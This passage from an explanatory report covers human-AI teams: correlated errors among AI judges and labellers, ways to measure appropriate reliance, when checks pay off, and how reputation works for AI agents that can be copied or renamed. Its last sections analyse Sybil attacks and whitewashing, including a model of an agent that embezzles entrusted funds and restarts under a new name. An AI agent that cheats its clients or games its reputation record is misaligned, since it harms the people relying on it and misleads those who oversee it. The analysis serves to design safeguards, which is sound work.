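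Ansari and colleagues' comparison does not exclude this explanation, because a judge that would itself recommend the wrong treatment will rank an answer recommending it more highly. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding names or rewriting answers in a neutral style might reduce favouritism but would not correct a mistake that the judge shares with the answer's author.

### Several people with several AIs

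In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied teams with several people and several AI systems, an arrangement missing from Hughes and Habli's 54 experiments. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players formed teams of up to three people, and each team had two AI teammates drawn from a pool of 16. For one type of question, the people agreed on an answer, then saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

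The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI's 59.4%. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for choosing the better AI answer with hindsight. The gain may be larger than in ordinary work, because the question writers targeted different weaknesses in people and AIs.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed correct help in 3.9% of opportunities, and that an AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. Both rates seem to include cases where the mistake was impossible. The 3.9% is out of 998 wrong first answers, and for many of those neither AI had the right answer. The 1.7% is out of 666 right first answers, and for many of those both AIs were right too.

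Teams did much worse when one AI confirmed their wrong answer and the other AI had the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases. There were only 31 such cases, but they accounted for about half of all the missed help. Gor and colleagues attribute the teams' choice to confirmation bias. It could also be a reasonable response to two answers against one, which would be good evidence if the team and the AI that agreed with it made their errors independently.

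The results for AIs that agreed with each other are less clear. Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance exceeded 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their table shows no over-reliance in the 421 cases where people were first right and the AIs agreed. The closest figure in the table is 12.9%, from 62 cases in which the AIs' answers conflicted with the people's. The AIs were probably right in nearly all of the 421 cases, so those cases do not show that people can resist a false consensus.

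### When people share errors

People's errors are also correlated. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions separately would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same three sets of questions. The estimate assumes that people are interchangeable and do not influence each other, so it leaves out much of what happens in a team.

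Labellers' errors can become much more correlated when they see the same advice. Suppose two labellers working alone are each wrong on about 10% of images, and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on about 1%. The team then shows them a classifier's suggestions, which are wrong 10% of the time. Each labeller independently accepts 60% of the wrong suggestions and errs on 2% of the other images. Each is now wrong on only 7.8% of images, but both are wrong on 3.6%, and their errors correlate at 0.42, so they are less likely to catch each other's errors.

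In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), Baker, Hinton and colleagues had 17 people search for targets in a simulated drone flight while coloured markers showed an AI's opinion. The researchers later combined the individual answers into simulated teams. When a fast AI gave wrong advice, individuals were right 50.2% of the time and teams of eight 74.1%. When a slower AI gave wrong advice, individuals were right 61.1% of the time and teams of eight 100%. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice made people's errors more correlated. But the slower AI was also more accurate overall, which may have affected how people treated it. Individuals also did worse with the fast AI, which would weaken a team's vote even if their errors were independent.

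### Do the remedies work?

The most common advice is to combine models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, using simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

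The formula for two models shows why the benefit is small. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that is wrong 15% of the time reduces it to 8.1%. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Giving each family one vote can still help if one family would otherwise dominate, but *Hidden Clones* (2026) notes that the benefit disappears when all the families are the same size.

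Another remedy is to record judgments before any discussion. This cannot remove errors that models learned in training, and Kohli's judges shared such errors even though none of them saw another's answers. It is more promising for people, whose errors may correlate because they saw the same advice. There is still little evidence that it helps. All of Gor and colleagues' teams recorded an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, so there was no comparison group, and Baker and colleagues' two AIs differed in more than timing. Recording a first answer does at least preserve independent evidence, which the planning agent could combine with the classifier's label even if the labeller later changes their mind.

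A team can also measure the correlations and give less weight to models that duplicate each other. Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with what independent judges would have reached. Weighting by correlation closed 21% of this gap on one set of questions but did worse than a simple vote on another, even though the method could use the right answers to set the weights. Estimating a confusion matrix for each judge, which normally assumes independent errors, lowered accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 70.7%.

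Using measured similarity to choose the models has given a small but more consistent gain than using it to weight their votes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how much structure two models' answers share by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress them together. They used answers to open-ended prompts unrelated to the later test questions. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

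These methods work best when somebody can check a sample of answers. When nobody can, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "this field is flooded" and "this field is dry". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the researchers' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could show that at least 11% were. The check does not catch two models that consistently call a flooded field dry.

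## Do better trust estimates lead people to rely on machines when they should?

A labeller whose trust in the classifier is perfectly calibrated can still accept every one of its mistakes, because knowing that ten labels in 100 are wrong doesn't show which ten to reject. People can identify the wrong labels only if the errors follow a pattern they can learn, as Marvin's did on the assembly line. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that if the errors are random, the best policy is to accept every answer from a machine that outperforms the person and none from a machine that doesn't.

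### Trust ratings and actual reliance

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but outcomes depend on what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their trust in an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation. Ratings tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. A high average rating could therefore come partly from people who hadn't looked at the evidence.

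People can also get better results without their trust becoming more accurate. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent drew up a plan and then carried it out, and some people could step in at either stage. Stepping in helped them repair poor plans and fix mistakes, but it didn't make their trust match the results, possibly because the agent's wrong plans looked plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks people made the plans worse.

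According to He and colleagues, Zhang and others found in an experiment that calibrating people's trust was not enough to improve their decisions.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To measure reliance directly, Schemmer and colleagues ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then ask for a final answer. They use two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
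- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a labeller judges 100 images before seeing the classifier's labels.

| First answer | Classifier | Images | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 67 | 67 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
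| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. An older method counts how often the labeller's final answer matched correct advice, which gives 79 out of 87, or 91%. This figure is higher because it includes 67 cases in which the labeller already had the right answer and had nothing to decide. Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases of initial agreement for this reason.

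A labeller who accepted everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so neither measure is informative alone. The two together don't replace accuracy either. The labeller discussed here improved from 77 right answers to 86, but would have got 87 by accepting every label.

Studies differ in what they measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues', and two used a third approach based on how far the technology dominates the person. Suppose a labeller first answers "dry", then sees the machine's correct label, "flooded", and switches. This is "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. In 13 of the experiments,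 though, the term "over-reliance" meant accepting wrong advice.

Only eight of the 22 studies measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. In those studies, an intervention that made people reject more advice, both good and bad, would look like a success. Twenty studies used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

### When a check is worth its cost

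A trust estimate is useful if it helps somebody decide what to check. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

- chance of error × chance that checking catches it × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong label leads to a loss of 1,000 points and a check costs 30 points of a labeller's time.

| Classifier's reliability | Chance that a check catches an error | Expected saving | Worth 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
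| 95% | 0.8 | 40 | Yes |
| 97% | 0.8 | 24 | No |
| 95% | 0.5 | 25 | No |
| 90% | 0.5 | 50 | Yes |

The break-even reliability is 96.25% with a good check and 94% with a poor one, so a team with poor checks should check less often unless it can improve them.

The trust estimate doesn't have to be very precise. A coordinator who thinks the classifier is 97% reliable when it is 95% reliable will skip a worthwhile check, but loses only 10 points per image on average. If the classifier is only 80% reliable, skipping the check loses an average of 130 points per image. Small errors in the estimate are also hard to avoid, because even 100 checked images aren't enough to reliably tell 95% from 97%.

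The chance that a person catches a machine's error deserves as much attention as the chance that the machine makes one. This differs from relative self-reliance, which leaves out errors that the person would have made too. In the example of 100 images, the labeller ended with the right answer on 7 of the classifier's 13 errors, so the chance of catching an error is 0.54, while relative self-reliance is 0.70.

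Checks can also do harm. If a labeller wrongly overturns 2% of correct labels, and each mistake loses 500 points by delaying a delivery, the saving of 40 points in the first row falls to 30.5, which is barely enough to justify checking.

People already follow something like this rule. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when a mistake would matter, as with an email to their boss, than when little is at stake, as with judging the mood of a tweet. But someone who adjusts correctly to the stakes can still be badly wrong about whether their checks work.

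### Checks that miss the error

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in the other two it passed those tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

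Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), with rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If an unfixed error loses 1,000 points and the agent is right 95% of the time, a check that fixes 75% of errors saves 37.5 points on average, while one that fixes 8% saves 4.

People were only slightly less confident in the finished code when they had missed the defect than when they had fixed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 4.12 when they had missed it and 4.30 when they had fixed it in the first round of tasks, and at 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

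In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases with revealing evidence, people failed to see what it meant.

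Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, mainly when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. People who caught one defect and missed another usually said they had been more thorough with the one they caught. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they may have spent some of that time on the repair.

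The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so the 39% figure can't be used to estimate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. The more important result for the relief team is that a labeller who feels sure after a check may have checked the wrong thing.

### What people add to a stronger machine

The labeller who ended with 86 right answers did better with the classifier than without it, but worse than the classifier alone. This seems to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combinations were more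 promising for creating content.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine sources that covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered the questions. After the researchers removed one source that was too easy for the AI, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time.

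The researchers then used whichever answer seemed more trustworthy, based on how confident the AI and the people were. The best version of this method was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

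Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. The case is weaker than it looks, because a significant gain and a non-significant one don't by themselves show that the two gains differ, and people's accuracy did not fall on questions that the AI got wrong. Those questions outnumbered the ones it got right and supplied about a third of the total gain. Still, the display did little to help people on the questions where their judgment was most needed. They tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was right.

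In another version, the AI split each question into parts, and people answered the parts where its confidence was lowest. This seemed to help with questions about long texts, where accuracy rose by 25 points, but it did not help with detecting deception. The AI split a question about a suspicious conversation on gardening into sub-questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the speaker was deceptive. Each of these results comes from a small number of questions.

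The participants were not experts, who might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes. A newer model would probably leave fewer mistakes to correct.

### Showing people the machine's confidence

A confidence figure, like an expression of doubt, helps people choose what to check only if it varies with the chance of error. Suppose the classifier displays 99% beside four-fifths of the images and 79% beside the rest, and both figures are accurate. Its overall reliability is then 95%. With the costs used earlier and a check that catches 80% of errors, checking every image gains an average of 10 points per image after the cost of checking. Checking only the doubtful fifth gains 27.6 points, averaged over all the images, because checking a doubtful image saves an average of 168 points before the cost of the check, while checking any other image saves only 8.

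Better-calibrated displays have not reliably led to better decisions in experiments. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) discusses two examples. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and others, people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed too high or too low. In one by Cao and others, displaying confidence helped, but it helped just as much when the figures were badly calibrated.

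One explanation, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is that people often have information the machine lacks. Suppose a classifier displays 80% confidence beside a set of images and labels 80% of them correctly. A labeller who grew up in the district finds a quarter of those labels suspicious. Half of the suspicious labels are correct, compared with 90% of the others, so the displayed figure is accurate on average but too high for the first group and too low for the second. A more useful display would account for the labeller's own confidence and show 50% for the suspicious labels and 90% for the rest.

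Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good way to settle disagreements. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and others that, when two or more predictors report calibrated confidence, no fixed, nontrivial rule for combining them is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst predictor.

### Combining answers or dividing the work

A program could combine the classifier's output with the labeller's answer, perhaps using a confusion matrix for the labeller, instead of showing the output to the labeller. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this generally loses some of what the labeller knows. A labeller who is 99% sure and one who is 55% sure both click "flooded", and a confusion matrix averages over the two cases. Asking for several independent human answers would recover some of the lost information.

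The combination can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of showing a flood because the ground is brown. A labeller who is right 80% of the time on flooded and unflooded images alike answers "flooded" for the same reason. If the program treats the answers as independent, it calculates 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 94%. If the labeller used only evidence that the classifier had already used, the correct figure is still 80%.

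Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with 28,997 picture classifications by 145 people. The best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined result. They then simulated a person who knew only a patient's age, sex and the position of a skin lesion, while the AI saw only the image. In this simulation, the best-calibrated AI did give the best combined result.

Another option is to send each case to either the person or the machine, which researchers call learning to defer. The program that assigns the cases may lack the information to tell which of the two would do better on each one. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of images from a town. A labeller is correct on 95% of images from streets they know and 65% of images from streets they don't, and half the images are from streets they know. If the program can't tell which streets the labeller knows, it has only their average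 accuracy of 80% to go on and will send everything to the classifier. If it could tell, it would send the familiar streets to the labeller and raise the team's accuracy from 85% to 90%. The simplest remedy here would be to let the labeller claim the streets they know.

### Explanations and feedback

Explanations have not reliably improved people's reliance on AI, even though they give the labeller reasoning to judge rather than just a number. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of explanations that pointed out which features had influenced an AI's answer. These explanations improved reliance in two studies, worsened it in two and made no difference in one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise found that explanations rarely led people and AI to do better together than either did alone.

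Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

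The overall score can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. If an AI is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, the share of appropriate decisions gains 4 points from cases where the AI is right and loses 1 point from cases where it is wrong, a net gain of 3 points.

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures can reveal this kind of trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation.

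*Adjust for Trust* explores giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, to try to reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance equally. This makes sense if the low trust is mistaken. But if a labeller has lost trust because the classifier is failing in the rain, a persuasive explanation could lead them to rely on it when they shouldn't.

Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the advice was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten had given participants the right answers as they went along. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people working with AI and either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

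| | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations, plausibly because it teaches people which explanations to believe. For example, a labeller who reads "smooth brown surface, probably a ploughed field" can learn to distrust that explanation only by finding out how often the area it describes was actually under water.

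The evidence is tentative. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the papers that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for several such differences. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) also reports a link between learning and appropriate reliance in an experiment with 100 people.

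In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They fixed 27.8% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks were aimed at something the task required. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Everybody received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

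A single visible failure had a briefer effect. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so how quickly the effect fades is very uncertain.

The relief team gets feedback slowly, and some of the classifier's errors are never discovered. Practice on stored images with known answers would give useful feedback faster, provided the images resemble those from the current flood.

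### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before or while they receive advice, for example by having them answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it and second opinions among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance. Displays of the AI's uncertainty and the common kinds of explanation had no effect in the experiments they list. Each of these findings rests on only a few experiments, and second opinions can backfire, as when the quiz teams kept a wrong answer because one of their AIs had confirmed it.

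Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer before they saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues' measures require this, but it is also a form of cognitive forcing. People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, so labellers who see the classifier's suggestion first may accept more of its errors than these experiments imply.

Thinking first takes effort, and people stop doing it if a system demands it too often. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. They recommend choosing carefully when to interrupt people, rotating who does the checking, training people to notice fatigue and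 giving them work that maintains their skills. Their position paper doesn't test these measures together.

The checking rule gives one way to choose when to require a check. Suppose a classifier is 79% sure of its labels for 20 images and 99% sure for another 80. If a labeller catches 80% of the errors, making them study the 20 doubtful images uses 600 points and saves 3,360 on average. Adding the other 80 uses another 2,400 points and saves 640. If the extra work also tires the labeller so much that they catch only half of the errors, checking all 100 images uses 3,000 points and saves 2,500. The team would then do better with no checks, and much better checking only the 20 doubtful images. To measure how much tiredness affects its labellers, the team could mix in a few images it knows are mislabelled, tell the labellers that it does this, and count how many they catch.

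## Can reputation work when a machine can be copied, renamed or updated?

A team's measurements of how often its planning agent is right apply to the software that was running at the time, and the supplier may have changed it since. People change too, but usually slowly, and nobody can replace a human labeller overnight with someone else who has the same name and record.

### What a record belongs to

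The name "planning agent" can stay on the coordinator's screen while almost anything behind it changes.

| What changes | Example | Why the old record misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier switches to a cheaper language model | The successes came from a different program |
| Version | The supplier retrains the same model | It may fail at drops it used to get right |
| Instructions and tools | Somebody tells it to favour speed, or connects a new map service | The same model now makes different choices |
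| Running copy | A second copy starts work in the next valley | It lacks the first copy's notes about a collapsed bridge |
| Operator | A new contractor takes over and stops refreshing the maps | The old contractor's care produced some of the successes |

Xia and Wang treat an agent as a combination of a base model, tools and a scaffold, the program that organises the model's work. In the AppWorld results they analysed, the best agent for payments and the best agent for music both used GPT-4o but had different scaffolds, so a single record for "GPT-4o" would have hidden the difference.

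Starting a new record after every change would avoid this problem but waste evidence. Suppose the planning agent has 180 successes and 20 failures, for a beta score of 0.90, when an update lowers its true success rate to 70%. It then succeeds in 14 of its next 20 deliveries. Keeping the whole old record gives a score of 0.88. Starting a new record gives 0.68, but it would have reset the score to 0.50 even if the update had been harmless. A compromise is to count each old outcome as a tenth of a new one, which gives 0.79. The right fraction depends on how much the update changed, which perhaps only the supplier knows.

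Copying also lets a team learn about a machine faster. If fifty identical copies work on similar tasks, the team can pool their records and learn in a day what would take fifty days with one copy. But a fault in one copy is probably in all of them, so replacing the failed copy with another is unlikely to help.

Reputation also has two functions, predicting how well a trustee will perform and giving the trustee a reason to behave well. Both depend on the same person when the trustee is a labeller, but they can depend on different things when it is a machine. Predictions about the planning agent should be based on its exact combination of model, instructions and tools, while the threat of a bad record can deter only someone whom that record would harm, usually the operator.

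### When a better machine makes a worse team

Even an update that improves a machine can hurt people who have learned when to trust it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients.

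Suppose the old version made five errors in every 100 patients, all of them on younger patients. The doctor checked younger patients herself and caught every error, so the team made no mistakes. The new version makes two errors in every 100 patients, but both are on patients she no longer checks. The team's accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 98%, even though the machine's rises from 95% to 98%.

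Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations and measure it as follows:

- compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the doctor's case the score is high, at 93/95 or 98%, but the measure counts every new error equally. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a stricter test, which an update passes only if it adds no errors in cases where a particular user trusts the machine. An update that added errors only on younger patients would still have passed, because the doctor was checking those patients anyway.

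They tested the effect of updates in the assembly-line game with Marvin. Each player judged 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. The compatible update raised players' scores. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than those whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

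Their performance settled again as they learned, so part of the harm was temporary. But they found out after every object whether they had been right. The relief team gets slower feedback, and another update could arrive before it has learned from the last one.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, a standard measure of how well the classifier ranked patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet the new version got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may exaggerate the usual disruption.

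Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. The training program normally adds up a loss for every example, which is larger when the classifier is further from the right answer. The modified program adds that loss a second time, multiplied by a chosen weight, for each example the old version got right. In their tests, a small weight made the new version more compatible and lowered its accuracy only slightly, while a large weight lowered it more.

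A team that buys its classifier can't retrain it this way, but the team can still run the old and new versions on stored images with known labels and show the labellers the kinds of image that only the new version gets wrong.

### Cheap names

An operator can escape a bad record by releasing the same software under a new name, which Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call whitewashing. Under the beta score, a newcomer starts at 0.50, so anyone with a lower score gains by starting again. EigenTrust removes this incentive by starting newcomers at zero, but that treats honest newcomers the same as cheats.

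In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that some unfairness of this kind is unavoidable when players can change names freely. In their model, players meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player gets −1. In every round some players leave and new ones arrive. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a player can take a new name at any time.

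With permanent names, players can cooperate with everybody except those who misbehaved in the previous round. With free names, this fails because a player can cheat, earn a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would soon collapse.

Treating newcomers worse than established players discourages name changes. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes cheats the newcomer in return, so a player loses more than it gains by changing names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.95 per round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where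 players occasionally make mistakes.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it has to deter people who value money differently. Suppose a poor player expects to earn about 10 from the whole game, and a rich player cares about money only a hundredth as much. Cheating gains 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to stop the rich player from cheating and re-entering. The poor player would never join, because the fee is far more than they expect to earn.

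Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is, then uses encryption to sign a pseudonym without seeing it. Other members can rely on the pseudonym being permanent without learning who is behind it, which matters in communities such as support groups for people with AIDS.

Limiting each person to one identifier works because people can't be copied. An intermediary could give each copy of a planning agent one identifier, but the operator could make another copy and request another identifier. The identifier would therefore have to belong to the operator. This would again deter misbehavior, but it would not show which version of the agent is running.

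### Fake witnesses

An operator can also use several names at once and have them praise each other, which researchers call a Sybil attack. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that a large class of reputation systems, those based on symmetric functions, cannot prevent it. In a symmetric function, a member's score depends only on the pattern of trust between members, so two members who swapped places in the pattern would also swap scores.

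The theorem holds because an attacker who can create unlimited identities can build a fake copy of the whole network, with a fake member for every real one and the same links between them. A symmetric function gives each fake member the same score as its real counterpart, so the fake leader scores as high as the real leader. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one identity. This version covers PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

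The theorem does not rule out systems that start from members the trustor already has reason to trust. One method, max-flow, treats trust links as pipes of different widths and scores a member by how much could flow to it from the trustor. If honest members give an attacker links with a total width of 3, no fake identity behind the attacker can score more than 3, no matter how highly the fakes rate each other.

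This protects the score of each identity, but the attacker can still overtake somebody else by lowering that member's score. Suppose the coordinator's link to an attacker has a width of 3 and her link to an honest labeller has a width of 1. The attacker also has a link of width 3 to the labeller, whose score is therefore 4. The attacker can move that outgoing link to a fake identity that receives no trust, which cuts the labeller's score to 1, below the attacker's 3. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as unable to protect rankings, and PathRank, which uses the shortest path of trust to each member, as protecting both scores and rankings.

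*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) counts max-flow as safe by both standards but argues that the standards are too weak. An attacker's hundred fake identities could each score 3, and if the team gave a job to everybody with a score of at least 3, the attacker would get a hundred extra jobs. Stannat and colleagues therefore consider the ratio of the fakes' total gain to the honest work the attacker has done. They look for systems that keep this ratio finite, so that nobody can take unlimited work from a network without contributing unlimited work to it.

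Choosing trusted starting points is not enough to prevent attacks that use fake identities. Stannat and colleagues cite an attack on personalised PageRank, a relative of EigenTrust, in which the attacker adds one fake identity and creates very strong trust links in both directions between it and the original.

Fake witnesses matter less when a program checks every result, as in Xia and Wang's setting, because the evidence is equally good no matter who reports it. But fake clients could still order easy jobs from the agent and so inflate trust in skills nobody has tested.

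### When a good name is worth keeping

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can, in each period, either work honestly for a fee or take part of the money entrusted to it, abandon its reputation and start again under a new name. The agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and both attract business.

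The model is simplest when reputations change very slowly. Business ranges from 0 to 1. With settings from the paper, an honest agent earns 6% of the business it handles, while a cheat takes 70% once and pays 0.05 to re-enter the market under a new identity, whose business starts at 0.01. If income one period later is worth 90% as much to the agent as income now, a steady income is worth ten times its amount per period.

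| | Business of 0.3 | Business of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Cheat and restart | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Stay honest, with a 10% deposit | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Cheat and restart, with a 10% deposit | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Without a deposit, the agent with more business cheats, while the agent with less business stays honest. A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose, but also more money to steal. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent values the future. If income one period later is worth 95% as much as income now, honest work is worth twice as much, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

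The deposit is a tenth of the business an agent handles, and an agent that cheats forfeits it. In the example, this is enough to keep both agents honest, even though tying up the money costs them 3% of the deposit each period. Gatta and colleagues show that larger deposits can lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because the cost of tying up more money makes each additional customer worth less to them. Deposits also favour operators with money to spare, much as entry fees do.

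Holding the operator liable would, like the deposit, reduce the expected gain from cheating. If the operator of a cheating machine had a one-in-five chance of having to repay the stolen money, the expected gain would fall from 70% to 56% of the business. That is a larger reduction than the deposit achieves, and it ties up no money, but it requires somebody to find the operator and a court that can make them pay.

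Gatta and colleagues compare two penalties for cheating. The agent either keeps its old name with a lower score or starts again with almost no record. In their simulations, cheating was generally attractive in fewer situations when the agent had to start again. A long record is valuable in itself and one bad rating does it little damage, so a system that counts a proven theft as one more failure leaves the thief with most of the benefit of past good conduct.

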